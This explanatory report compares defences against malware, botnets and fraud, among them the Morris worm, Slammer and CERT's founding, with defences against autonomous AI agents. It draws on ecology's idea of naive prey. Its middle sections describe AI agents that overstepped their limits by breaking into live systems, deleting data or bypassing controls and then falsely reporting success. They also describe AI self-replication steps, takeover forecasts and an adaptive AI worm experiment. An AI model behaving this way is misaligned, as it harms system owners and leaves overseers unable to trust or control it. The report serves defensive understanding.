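# Experience with malware, botnets and online fraud as preparation for autonomous AI agents

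## The threats defenders know, and what it would mean to be prepared

Malware is software written to act against the interests of the owner of the machine it runs on. Companies, governments and volunteers have fought it since the 1980s, together with the spam and fraud that grew up around it. They built antivirus firms, police units that seize criminals' servers, bank departments that freeze suspicious payments and emergency teams that share warnings. In 2026 these institutions met a different kind of intruder, programs built on language models that work out their own way into a system. Whether experience with the older threats prepares defenders for the newer one depends on how similar the two are in the ways that matter for defence, and on what "prepared" means.

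### The older threats

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without a person's help. The classic example is the Morris worm, which spread through the early internet in November 1988. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines controlled by one operator, and the servers and channels the operator uses to direct them are called command and control. In 2016 a group of cybercriminals used malware called Mirai to build a botnet from routers, internet-connected cameras and other everyday devices, then flooded Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic from it. The flood also hit Dyn, a company whose computers translated website names into network addresses. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter went offline for many users in the United States and parts of Europe. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech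 professor who co-wrote a study of Mirai, told Engadget that people in his field had not thought such devices would be useful to an attacker.

Spam is unsolicited advertising or bait sent in bulk. In April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two lawyers in Arizona, posted an advertisement for their immigration services to thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, a forerunner of today's web forums, and imitators followed.

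In automated fraud, programs do the stealing, and they can do it faster and more often than a person could. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, receives reports of security incidents, coordinates the response and warns others. On 9 October 2026 it warned lenders and payment firms about intruders who stole the digital keys that a lender's systems use to instruct a bank to pay out money. Hindustan Times reported that the thieves used the keys from the lender's own approved servers, sent the funds to "mule" accounts that receive stolen money and pass it on, and deleted the logs. Because the key and the server were both the right ones, the instructions looked legitimate to the bank. CERT-In thought that AI-assisted tools may have played a part.

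These threats run into one another. Mirai spread much as a worm does, botnets send spam, and spam finds victims for fraud.

Defenders use a fairly small set of methods against these threats. They look for a signature, a fixed pattern such as a file fingerprint or byte sequence that identifies known malware. They also use behavioural detection, which raises an alarm based on what a program or account does, whatever its code looks like. If both fail, the intruder's dwell time, the time between entry and discovery, grows. Defenders also go after whatever attackers need to operate. A service that many attackers depend on and that defenders can close, such as a complicit hosting company, is called a chokepoint.

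### AI agents, and three ways they cause trouble

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that receives a goal and tools and chooses its own steps. It works in a loop in which the model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. Unlike a chatbot, which waits after each answer, an agent can go on for hours, trying one approach after another. The loop lets an adaptive agent work out a method for each target and change that method when it fails, whereas scripted malware uses attack methods its author fixed before release.

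A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts outside what its developer or operator authorised. Some specialists dislike the phrase because it suggests that the agent has a will. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told Gulf News in September 2026 that the agents in that summer's incidents had done what their training taught them, inside test environments with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne blamed negligence for the best-known break-in, at the AI company Hugging Face. Both may well be right, but the definition used here requires only that an agent went past a limit somebody set, whether or not it has a will.

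Most of the public alarm has been about agents that strayed beyond their task while a developer was testing them. On 15 October 2026 CERT-In said that several AI companies had voluntarily reported that models under test had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records there, including personal data. The organisations had not noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed similar break-ins, and press reports describe one by Google's Gemini model. Agents also stray outside the laboratories. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber described a more ordinary version, in which an agent deletes data or bypasses a control and sometimes then reports that the task went fine. By 30 October the AI security company Manifold Security had listed 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful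 actions that their operators did not intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Because the list includes only published incidents, it gives a minimum number of cases and is a poor guide to how often agents stray.

Criminals also run agents. CERT-In found a financially motivated campaign against Indian targets that used free toolkits designed for security testers, who attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. Such toolkits can carry out much of an attack on their own. CERT-In found many copies, some of them renamed, on servers in several countries, and said the tools had cut the time from first entry to final damage from days to a few hours. These agents obey their operators, so they count as rogue only if the developer of the underlying model forbade such use. The developer may be unable to enforce that ban if the model is open-weight,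 meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's servers.

No one has publicly shown an agent that keeps itself running in the outside world with nobody in charge. Such agents remain a forecast, and the most prominent forecasts come from Anthropic, a company that sells AI models. Its head, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two of the company's researchers, argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes.

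An AI agent that copies itself between machines has to complete five steps: find a target on the network, gain the right to run code on it, transfer the model and its supporting software, get the model running there, and repeat from the new machine. Models that might be small enough to run on consumer devices can do many of these steps individually but make mistakes when they combine them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole cycle, but on emulated devices with a debugging port that required no authentication, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. Anthropic concedes that it has not shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices. The AI worm that Mogensen (2026) described in June in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* was also a researchers' prototype.

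Outside experts mostly expect self-replicating models to arrive but disagree about how much they will matter. Bailey thinks they are coming but calls it an open question whether they will have the consequences Anthropic describes. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Gulf News a few weeks before the Anthropic study that an AI takeover of the internet was unlikely soon, because the cleverest models need huge data centres just to run. Zhou and Freeman do not refute him, since their candidates are small models. If he and they are both right, the first agent to spread on its own will be fairly weak.

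A defender's options depend largely on who can stop the agent. A developer can end a test that has gone wrong. Police can arrest a criminal who runs an agent, and banks can cut off his income. A self-sustaining agent has no human operator, and if it runs on thousands of household devices, there is no central point to shut down.

### Three tests, borrowed from ecology

Ecologists have spent decades studying a comparable problem, the arrival of a predator that the local animals have never met. Some introduced predators do far more damage than native ones, and the usual explanation is that the prey are naive, meaning that they lack experience of the newcomer and fail to defend themselves. The kakapo, a flightless New Zealand parrot, nests on the ground and gives mating calls that a predator can trace. It had no experience of mammalian predators when people brought them to the islands, and *Predicting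 Predator Recognition in a Changing World* (Carthey and Blumstein, 2018) put the surviving population at 126 birds.

Early work treated prey as either naive or not. *Alien predation and the effects of multiple levels of prey naiveté* (Banks and Dickman, 2007) divided naivety into levels. The most naive prey do not recognise the predator and do nothing. Others recognise the danger but respond wrongly, for instance by freezing when the predator hunts by smell. A third group responds correctly by running, but dies because the new predator is faster. Later work added prey that over-respond, hiding so long that they lose the chance to feed.

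These levels give three tests that a defence against AI agents has to pass. The first is recognition, which means noticing the intruder soon enough to act. The organisation doesn't need to know at this point whether the intruder is an agent or a person. That matters for the second test, choice of response, which is whether the chosen measure works against this kind of enemy. The third test is strength, or whether the right measure is quick and thorough enough. CERT-In gives the example of organisations that repaired only part of the problem and were attacked again within days, on a larger scale. A response can also be too strong, as it would be if a firm blocked every automated visitor and so shut out its own customers' software.

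### When experience of a similar enemy helps

Animals are sometimes ready for a predator they have never met. Cox and Lima (2006), in *Naiveté and an aquatic–terrestrial dichotomy in the effects of introduced predators*, argued that land animals on continents are seldom naive towards new predators, because past movements of species have exposed them to many kinds of predator and this varied history prepares them for others. Freshwater animals are often naive, which would explain why introduced predators do so much harm in lakes and rivers.

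Bandicoots, small Australian marsupials, offer a comparison. *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* (Carthey and Banks, 2012) reports, from a survey of Sydney residents, that bandicoots avoided backyards with dogs but not backyards with cats, although Europeans brought both animals about 200 years ago. The likely reason is the dingo, a close relative of the dog that reached the mainland some 4,000 years ago. Dingoes never reached Tasmania. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* (Frank, Carthey and Banks, 2016) reports a similar survey of 548 residents of Hobart, the Tasmanian capital, which found no sign that bandicoots avoided either pet, even though residents reported kills by both. Both surveys relied on volunteers' reports, and the two cities have partly different species of bandicoot, so the evidence supports the dingo explanation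 without settling it.

How closely two predators are related is evidently an unreliable guide to whether prey that know one will recognise the other. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* reports that skinks on one island avoided black rats, apparently because Pacific rats had lived there for some 3,000 years. Yet Frank and colleagues cite skinks that reacted to the smell of Pacific rats but ignored that of black rats (also called ship rats). Carthey and Blumstein discuss a better guide, the predator "archetype", a set of predators that the same defences work against. By that standard, an AI agent resembles a botnet or a human burglar only to the extent that the same defences stop it.

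AI-driven attacks already closely resemble earlier ones in the weaknesses they exploit. CERT-In traced every recent AI-driven incident it had seen to weaknesses that defenders have known how to fix for years, such as passwords left in public code, control panels open to the internet and unpatched software.

### When the likeness misleads

Sih, Bolnick and colleagues (2010), in *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions*, explain how experience can fail to protect prey from a new predator, depending on the cues they use. An animal that reacts only to the scent of one particular predator will ignore a new one with a different scent. An animal that reacts to a general sign of danger, such as the smell of injured neighbours, will detect more new predators but will also react when there is no threat. Defenders of computers face the same trade-off. Signatures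 are specific cues, so they miss an intruder that writes fresh code, while behavioural detection catches a wider range of intruders but raises more false alarms.

A new threat that resembles a familiar one closely enough to trigger the old response can do more harm than one that resembles nothing familiar. Sih and colleagues describe New Zealand mudsnails, now living in North America, that burrow or hide under rocks when they sense crayfish. Hiding works against fish, but crayfish often live under the rocks, and the snails suffer heavy losses (the observation was unpublished at the time). European water voles likewise flee into their burrows from the introduced American mink, but female mink are slim enough to follow. For such prey, hiding takes effort and also leads to deaths. Defenders would make the equivalent mistake with AI agents if they saw many machines acting in concert, took them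 for a botnet, and spent weeks hunting for a command-and-control server when each machine carried its own copy of the model.

Recognizing a threat can also do little to protect against it. A meta-analysis of 94 responses to predator cues, *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators*, found that the mammals consistently treat foxes as a threat, possibly again because of their history with dingoes. Yet foxes and cats are largely to blame for Australia's mammal extinctions, the worst record of any country.

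### Where the comparison is loose

Prey learn about predators mostly by being hunted, either within a lifetime or over generations as the vulnerable die. Marmots warn each other with alarm calls, but only within earshot. Institutions can also learn from research and from other victims' reports. For example, a hospital can adopt a fix that another victim worked out, and researchers can build a worm in a closed laboratory to see what stops it. This should let institutions move through the levels far faster than bandicoots, provided that victims and developers share what they know.

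Institutions can also defend themselves without recognising an attacker. Changing a password stops an intruder who has the old one, even if the owner never learns of the attempt, so failing to recognise the intruder need not be fatal, though it usually is for prey. But the threat also changes quickly. Bandicoots did not learn about cats in two centuries, and an AI developer may replace its models several times in a year, which leaves defenders far less time to learn about each one.

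Institutions also differ in how prepared they are. A company the size of Google can shore up its defences against a new kind of attack, while a school, hospital or water plant may need years to patch its software, so the same agent can face prepared and unprepared defenders at the same time.

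## The Morris worm of 1988 and the founding of CERT

In November 1988 the internet linked about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, research laboratories and military sites. The people who ran them often knew one another and did little to secure them. On the evening of 2 November Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto this network, and by the next morning machines were stalling across the United States. According to Dark Reading's *The Morris Worm Turns 30*, he later said that he had wanted to gauge the internet's size and had meant no harm. A court convicted him of a computer crime in 1990. The defenders had no emergency team to call, no agreed procedure and no experience with a worm on this scale.

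### How the worm got in

*The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), an analysis written at Purdue University within weeks of the outbreak, describes a worm that could infect only Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers running versions of UNIX derived from Berkeley's. The worm had four ways to break into these machines.

One way the worm spread was through the mail program sendmail. Sendmail had a debugging option that let a tester address a message to a command instead of a person, and the receiving machine would then run whatever the message contained. The worm used the option to mail a short program to its target.

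The worm also broke in through the finger service, which reports who is logged in to a machine. The service read each request into a fixed space in memory without checking its length. The worm sent 536 bytes, more than the space could hold, and the excess overwrote the address where the computer would resume work afterwards. A VAX then ran instructions hidden in the message, which opened a command line for the worm, while on a Sun the same message only crashed the service.

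The worm also guessed passwords. UNIX stored them in scrambled form in a file that any user could read. The worm scrambled its own guesses in the same way and compared the results, so no security log recorded the failed attempts. It tried a blank password, then the user's name and simple variants of it, then 432 words that it carried, then the machine's own spelling dictionary of 24,474 words. Spafford cites earlier experience suggesting that the simple variants alone may open up to 30 per cent of accounts where users are careless. People reused passwords, so a correct guess often opened the same person's accounts on other machines.

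Finally, many machines kept lists of other machines whose users could log in without a password. From an account on a listed machine, the worm could move straight to any machine that listed it.

The rest of the procedure hardly varied. The short program arrived as source code, which the target machine compiled. The program then connected back to the infecting machine and fetched the main worm in two versions, one for each type of computer. The new worm called itself "sh", the name of the ordinary UNIX command interpreter, and deleted its files. About every three minutes it replaced itself with a fresh copy so that no process ran for long. It then searched local files for the addresses of more machines.

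Most of these weaknesses were already known. Eichin and Rochlis, who were on the MIT team that fought the worm, note in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) that several people had told Berkeley about the debugging option during an earlier release of the system. Spafford adds that experienced programmers knew it was dangerous to read input without checking its length but kept doing it.

### Why the machines stalled

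A new copy was supposed to check whether another was already running on the same machine. It tried to connect to a fixed local port, and if a copy answered, one of the two, chosen at random, would mark itself to quit. But one time in seven the new copy skipped the check and never took part in later ones. Spafford calls such copies "immortal". He suspects Morris feared that an administrator could run a fake worm on that port to make the real ones quit.

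If neighbouring machines reinfect a computer 70 times, the expected number of immortal copies is 70 × 1/7 = 10. The standard deviation is about 3, so most such computers would end up with between 7 and 13. The probability of having none is (6/7)⁷⁰, about one in 50,000, and after only five reinfections a computer is more likely than not to have at least one. A check that fails one time in seven therefore divides the copies' rate of growth by seven but does not limit their number.

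Ten is also an underestimate of how many copies a real machine carried, because the check had other faults. A copy that had lost the draw did not quit until it had worked through its lists of targets and tried at least ten dictionary words. Copies that arrived within a few seconds of one another found no other copy listening, and all but one of them then gave up listening and escaped every later check. On an overloaded machine the exchange between two copies could time out, so both survived and added to the load. Every copy went on guessing passwords and attacking neighbouring machines. Spafford reports that some machines ran out of memory space or room for new processes and failed completely.

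### Recognition: a bug gave the worm away

Eichin and Rochlis think the faulty check was critical to the worm's failure, because the overload prompted people to investigate. Russell Brand, a computer scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, was editing a paper from home when the load on his machine rose a thousandfold within seconds. He found oddly named files and processes and called fellow students at Berkeley, who had already found the worm on their machines.

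People missed or dismissed the less obvious signs of the worm. Cornell's mail logs contain tests of the mail attack from 19 October, two weeks before the release, but an analyst traced them only after the outbreak. On the night of the release, Pascal Chesnais of MIT's Media Lab saw strange processes some time after 10 pm, took them for a local program out of control, killed them and went out to dinner. At about 4 am another MIT student saw one odd error message and ignored it because he had coursework to finish.

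The Defense Communications Agency had the widest view of the networks because it ran the monitoring centres for ARPANET, the Pentagon's research network, and MILNET, its unclassified military one. Its staff said at a review six days later that the worm's spread had looked like "routine host activity", according to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). They learned of the attack only when people telephoned early on Thursday morning.

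One site, the research institute SRI, noticed the worm by its behaviour, when unusual commands and far too many entries appeared in its audit logs. Its researchers were building an early intrusion-detection system and believed that an improved prototype would have raised the alarm, since the worm made network services run a compiler and open unusual ports. They had an interest in promoting their own unfinished system, but behavioural detection today relies on the same reasoning.

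Defenders recognised the attack at individual sites, where the first reports outside Cornell came about four hours after the release, but they failed to recognise it centrally. The sites' success also depended on the attacker's mistake. Scherlis and Squires (1988), two officials at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, warned in their memo *Account of the 2 November 1988 internet virus* that ordinary users would not notice a small infection so easily, and that the author could have made the worm less noticeable.

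### Response: cutting the mail

Many sites shut off their mail after hearing that the worm travelled by it. The worm kept spreading by other routes, but the warnings and repairs sent by mail stopped. At 3.10 am Chesnais posted a notice at the Media Lab that the laboratory would refuse mail until somebody found a way to kill the virus and a way to tell everyone about it without using mail.

Eichin and Rochlis compared the measures that sites tried:

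| Measure | Did it stop the worm? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting from the network | Yes | Cut the site off from advice and fixes |
| Turning off mail | No | Blocked warnings, also for sites further down the line |
| Removing the debugging option from the mail program | Only with other fixes | None for users |
| Closing or repairing the finger service | Only with other fixes | Closing it annoyed users; repairing it required source code |
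| Replacing guessable passwords | Only with other fixes | Much work for administrators |
| Renaming the compiler and linker | Yes | Some inconvenience for programmers |
| Creating a directory called "sh" where the worm assembled itself | Yes | Hardly any, though attempted infections still used processor time |

The most important message held up by the mail shutdown was a warning from someone who knew how the worm worked. Morris had seen that it was replicating far faster than he expected and consulted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3.34 on Thursday morning Sudduth posted an anonymous message to a mailing list that many network administrators read. He wrote that a virus might be loose and gave three steps to stop it, including repairing or closing the finger service. Eichin and Rochlis remark that at that hour only the worm's originator could have known that detail.

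The message went through Brown University to a relay computer that was offline for most of the crisis, and it was held there. Eichin and Rochlis put the total delay at about 26 hours, and a retrospective in Communications of the ACM repeats the figure. But the time stamps that Eichin and Rochlis print run from 3.34 on Thursday morning to 5.59 on Saturday morning, just over 50 hours, and they recall first reading the message that Saturday afternoon. By either figure it arrived too late to help, because the MIT team had worked out the finger attack on its own at about 6 pm on Thursday. A Berkeley researcher had found the attack ten hours before that and mailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over.

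Eichin and Rochlis thought disconnecting was also a mistake, because isolated sites could neither report what they saw nor receive repairs. They point out that MIT and Berkeley worked well together because neither ever left the network. But isolation seems to have worked where defenders had another way to communicate. Livermore cut its connections before dawn on Thursday, and the worm infected only six of its 825 unclassified computers. Its staff stayed on the telephone to Berkeley throughout, adapted Berkeley's repair for their own machines, and restored the internal network within a day. They used printed memos at the gates to tell arriving employees what to do.

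Spafford recalled that many of the people he needed to reach knew him only online, and that they did not have one another's phone numbers. On Thursday evening he set up a mailing list called Phage, which carried messages almost at once despite the failures elsewhere. People also could not check who was offering them a repair. When the MIT team rang Berkeley at 5.45 on Friday morning to exchange code, it had trouble persuading the man who answered that it was not the attacker. The team gave him a number that he could verify in a public directory, but he never rang back.

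### Strength: what made a quick repair possible

Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted the first repair at 5.58 am on Thursday, about 13 hours after the release. It closed the mail program's debugging option and advised administrators to rename the compiler and the linker, the tool that joins pieces of a program together. Nobody at Berkeley yet understood the finger attack, but the renaming worked against it too, because the worm had to compile and link itself on each new machine however it got in. Livermore installed only the mail repair on one VAX, reconnected it, and saw the worm return.

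Bostic could write a repair so quickly because he had the source code of the programs under attack. Eichin and Rochlis found that every site that made quick progress had the UNIX source, while sites with only the compiled programs waited for others. Los Alamos National Laboratory also had no UNIX expert. It received conflicting advice all day, got its first patch on Thursday evening, and struggled to tell which fixes were reliable or who had written them.

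The second advantage was the people available. Most of the MIT team belonged to a student computing club, and the Berkeley group had help from visitors in town for a UNIX workshop. Members of a group at MIT captured a running copy of the worm on Thursday, and by 9 pm one of them had written a program that decoded its hidden text. After midnight they divided the worm's routines among themselves and translated them back into readable code by hand, finishing by Friday morning. They also ran the worm on a small isolated network to see what it attacked, but could not start it until they had translated enough to know what instructions it expected.

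Researchers analysing the worm wrongly believed for hours that it was sending messages to a Berkeley computer. It contained code to do so, but an error by Morris kept it from sending any. At the review on 8 November, an MIT draft still had the reinfection check backwards, with copies checking for one another only one time in fifteen. The published analysis corrected this to copies skipping the check one time in seven.

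Above all, the team was studying a program that did not change, so what they learned from one copy held for thousands. The "sh" directory in the table is an example. Spafford's listing of the commands shows that the worm looked for an old file named "sh" and would have used a different name if it had found one it could not delete. The check ignored directories, so the worm tried to write its program over the directory and failed every time, on every machine. An intruder that tried another name after the first failure would have quickly got past the obstacle.

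The defence ended the outbreak but was too slow to prevent it. Cliff Stoll, an astronomer at Harvard who was tracking the spread, estimated that the worm had reached about 1,000 machines by 4 am on Thursday, before anyone had posted a repair. By 6 pm on Friday he judged it nearly gone, though an Army laboratory that had set out a machine as bait caught a live copy half an hour after midnight. The delay did little harm because the worm destroyed nothing. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, concluded that with a few changes the program could have caused widespread damage.

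The mix of machines also limited the worm's spread. Most computers on the network were neither Suns nor VAXes running Berkeley's software, so they were never in danger. In CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), Spafford observed that there are now fewer standard operating systems, which makes it easier for one attack to work everywhere.

The same people disagreed about how much of their work to publish. Berkeley and MIT published their fixes but withheld the decompiled source code, fearing that somebody would add a destructive line or two and release it again. Spafford thought withholding it could only delay this, since by 8 December he knew of at least eleven decompiled versions. When a Purdue colleague put a rawer listing online, the National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency, pressed Purdue to remove it, and the file came down after the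 university's president was called. The MIT team considered that listing harmless because any infected site could produce one.

### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

Nobody counted the machines that the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 goes back to Thursday evening, when a Boston television crew came to MIT. Staff told the crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts, a number from an engineers' meeting the month before, and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis admit that the 10 per cent was "a pure guess". Some reporters explained that extrapolating from it gave as many as 6,000 machines, while others wrote that at least 6,000 had been hit. GAO used "up to 6,000", and histories have repeated the number since.

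Even a correct infection rate for MIT would have been a poor guide to the rest of the network. The six machines infected at Livermore were less than 1 per cent of its unclassified computers, while a Stanford administrator reported that the worm had reached most of the UNIX machines on a campus with some 2,500 computers. The evidence supports no figure more precise than Spafford's "thousands". GAO's estimates of the cost ranged from $100,000 to $10 million. No organisation at the time had the job of collecting reports from victims.

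### From a memo to an emergency team

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center brought together more than 75 people from government, universities and industry for the review. They agreed on 11 recommendations, including a centre where site managers could report problems and get solutions at any hour, a team of specialists ready to analyse hostile code, and a way to authenticate repairs. They also wanted telephone lines playing recorded instructions in case the network went down. The review acknowledged that an "old boy network" of computer scientists, not government staff, had beaten the worm, and that any new arrangement would need the scientists' trust. Eichin and Rochlis, who attended, doubted that the recommendations would be effective. They also noticed that no computer manufacturer had come, although manufacturers supplied much of the vulnerable software.

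Scherlis and Squires sent their memo to DARPA's director the same day. It proposed a National Computer Infection Action Team to coordinate the response in an emergency, check rumours of new viruses, and lead discussion of prevention. The rumours mattered because a hoax in May 1988 had sent administrators rushing to defend against a virus that did not exist. Senior officers would give the team authority, a middle layer would do the government's staff work, and the core would be "Associates", elite programmers from industry, universities and government who would serve in rotation. The team would have a free telephone number, a list of experts to call, and two computers, one on the internet and one reachable by telephone line if the internet failed.

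On 14 November 1988 senior defence officials met to assess the attack, and *Communications of the ACM* dates the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to that day. The date marks the decision to create CERT more than its opening, since the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), stamped 5 December, describes prototype efforts getting under way at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The officials credited the mild outcome to "a few talented people" and to the nature of this particular virus. They asked for a national centre staffed day and night so that the next response would not depend on a few people's talent or the nature of the virus.

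The public announcement followed on 6 December. In a copy headed 13 December, DARPA (1988) gave CERT the task of serving researchers on the internet and presented it as a prototype for teams in other communities. The Energy Department opened its own team, the Computer Incident Advisory Capability (CIAC), at Livermore on 1 February 1989 to give the department's sites round-the-clock help. GAO's *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989), presented as testimony to Congress in July, still listed the lack of a single focal point for security among the weaknesses that had let the worm spread.

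In October 1989 the new teams faced a second worm, WANK ("Worms Against Nuclear Killers"), which spread among VAX computers on networks used by NASA and the Energy Department. These machines ran a different operating system, VMS, so the repairs made in 1988 did not help. The worm broke into accounts that had obvious passwords, such as the user's own name, and replaced the log-in message with an anti-nuclear slogan. NASA, CIAC and CERT all responded, each serving a different set of users. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990 to share information among such teams, traces its origin to the poor coordination during this incident.

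Scherlis told *Communications of the ACM* that CERT's founders had expected from the start that there would be many teams and that something would have to link them. He thought a single team would have failed, because "nobody would trust that team sufficiently". By the time of that interview, FIRST had 313 member teams in 68 countries, and CERT had built secure channels to about 800 software developers, the group absent from the 1988 meeting. Such a system can only pass on what victims notice and choose to report, and Spafford complained in 2023 that some organisations still refuse to disclose break-ins.

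## How an adaptive agent differs from scripted malware

Berkeley's first repair in 1988 worked at many sites because every copy of the Morris worm attacked in the same way. Defenders later relied on the same uniformity against much faster worms. An adaptive agent can remove this advantage by attacking each machine differently, but it is slower, makes more mistakes and needs far more computing power than scripted malware.

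### How a scripted worm spreads

Many worms of the early 2000s picked internet addresses at random, tried a single attack on each and copied themselves wherever it worked. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) modelled the spread of such worms with the logistic equation, which epidemiologists use for a disease in a finite population.

Suppose that N machines on the internet have the flaw and that the worm has infected a share *a* of them. At the start, each infected machine finds and infects K others per unit of time. Later, some of the vulnerable machines it finds already carry the worm, so it infects only K(1−a) new ones. With N·a machines attacking, the number of new infections in a short time dt is N·a × K(1−a) × dt. Dividing by N gives the growth of the infected share:

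da/dt = K·a(1−a)

While *a* is small, 1−a is close to 1 and the infection grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2/K, or about 0.69/K. Growth is fastest when the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines, and then slows because more and more of its attempts reach machines that are already infected.

K is the number of times a second that a copy hits a vulnerable machine. It depends on how fast the copy scans and how common the flaw is. These worms scanned a space of 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion. If N machines are vulnerable and a copy tries s addresses a second, K = s × N/2³².

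SQL Slammer, also known as Sapphire, is the best test of the formula. It appeared on Saturday 25 January 2003 and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The whole worm fitted into one packet of 404 bytes, which it sent without waiting for a reply, so a copy could scan as fast as its network connection allowed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, counted about 75,000 infected machines and estimated that each copy averaged 4,000 scans a second early on. These figures give:

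K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion ≈ 0.07 per second

The doubling time is then 0.69/0.07, or about 10 seconds, compared with a published measurement of 8.5 seconds, give or take one. The count of 75,000 was a lower bound, and about 88,000 vulnerable machines would account for the difference. The measurements are also a little rough, since Moore and colleagues put K at 7 per minute, which implies a doubling time of about 6 seconds.

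A worm that starts on one machine and doubles every 10 seconds infects half of 75,000 machines in a little over two and a half minutes. Slammer's scanning levelled off after about three minutes, partly because its own traffic had filled the networks, and within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. Within the hour many sites were blocking the port it used, which relieved the networks but came too late to limit the infection.

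The same formula works for Code Red, a slower worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Code Red waited for an answer to each probe, which held it to about six scans a second, according to the presentation *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. The internet-measurement group CAIDA (2001) counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours. Putting the scan rate and the number of infected computers into the formula gives a K of 1.8 per hour. Staniford and colleagues got the same value by fitting the equation to one site's traffic records.

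An earlier version of Code Red barely spread. Its random number generator started from the same value on every machine, so every copy attacked the same lists of addresses. The infection grew linearly rather than exponentially because new copies repeated work already done instead of adding to the attack.

### Why one patch ends it

A worm's growth rate, K, is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, N, so every machine that an owner repairs slows the worm everywhere. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July and started again on 1 August from infected machines whose clocks were wrong. The code was the same, but K had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7 per hour. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to less than 40 per cent of its earlier level, so owners had repaired more than half of them in eleven days.

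If every owner installs the patch, N is zero and the worm cannot spread. In practice it can die out before every machine is patched, because owners also clean infected machines, which the simple equation leaves out. The number of copies falls once cleaning removes them faster than they infect new machines.

The weak point is getting people to install the patch. Microsoft had issued the one for Slammer about six months before the worm appeared. Organisations were also slow to patch against WannaCry, a worm that encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, with severe effects on the National Health Service. The health service's digital arm had sent critical alerts in March and April telling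 organisations to patch. Computing's *NHS could have avoided WannaCry simply by patching Windows 7* quotes the auditors' finding that every infected organisation "shared the same vulnerability", and adds that a patch had been available for two months.

WannaCry also shows how a single discovery can defeat a fixed program. Before doing damage, its code looked up an unregistered web address and stopped if the address answered. On the evening of the attack, a researcher registered the address. Because every copy made the same check, this worked as a kill switch on all copies that could reach the internet.

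Every copy of scripted malware also has the same mistakes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) describes how the worm's author made an arithmetic error in the code that picked targets, which limited each copy to part of the internet. The worm overcame this limit only because its copies started from different points and so covered different parts.

A worm can carry several attacks without being adaptive. Nimda, released in September 2001, probably had at least five ways to spread, including email attachments and back doors left by another worm. It was harder to keep out than Code Red, and it got past many firewalls by spreading through email. But its author had fixed these methods before releasing it, so defenders could block them one by one.

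### An experiment with an adaptive worm

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto, Cambridge and other institutions published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which reports what they describe as the first worm that works out its attacks as it goes and runs on its victims' computing power. They tested it on a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, isolated from the internet. The machines ran Linux and Windows, and some simulated small devices such as a printer and a camera. The team withheld the details needed to rebuild the worm and briefed the Canadian government before publishing. The paper was still under peer review when it appeared.

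The researchers had planted at least one weakness on every machine. Some were well-known software flaws, including the one WannaCry used. Others were mistakes an administrator or programmer might make, such as default passwords, logins reused across machines, or a web form that passed whatever a visitor typed straight to the database. The worm had no prior information about which machine had which weakness.

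The worm made its decisions using an open-weight model published in 2025, which the researchers had not retrained. The model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each of the 15 runs started with one copy on one machine and lasted seven days without human direction.

On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines per run, took full control of 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. Copies made further copies for about five generations on average and seven at most. The paper reports that the worm took over 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure is the share of machines whose weakness it had identified. The share of the whole network was 70 per cent.

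Taking over a machine was the hardest step, and the worm succeeded in 44 per cent of its attempts. In two-thirds of the failures, the agent found the right weakness and chose a suitable technique but then wrote faulty code, for instance with mismatched quotation marks. In another quarter of the failures, it identified the type of weakness but not which part of the machine had it. Once it had control, it installed a copy of itself 88 per cent of the time, using tools that the researchers had prepared because the model was bad at this step.

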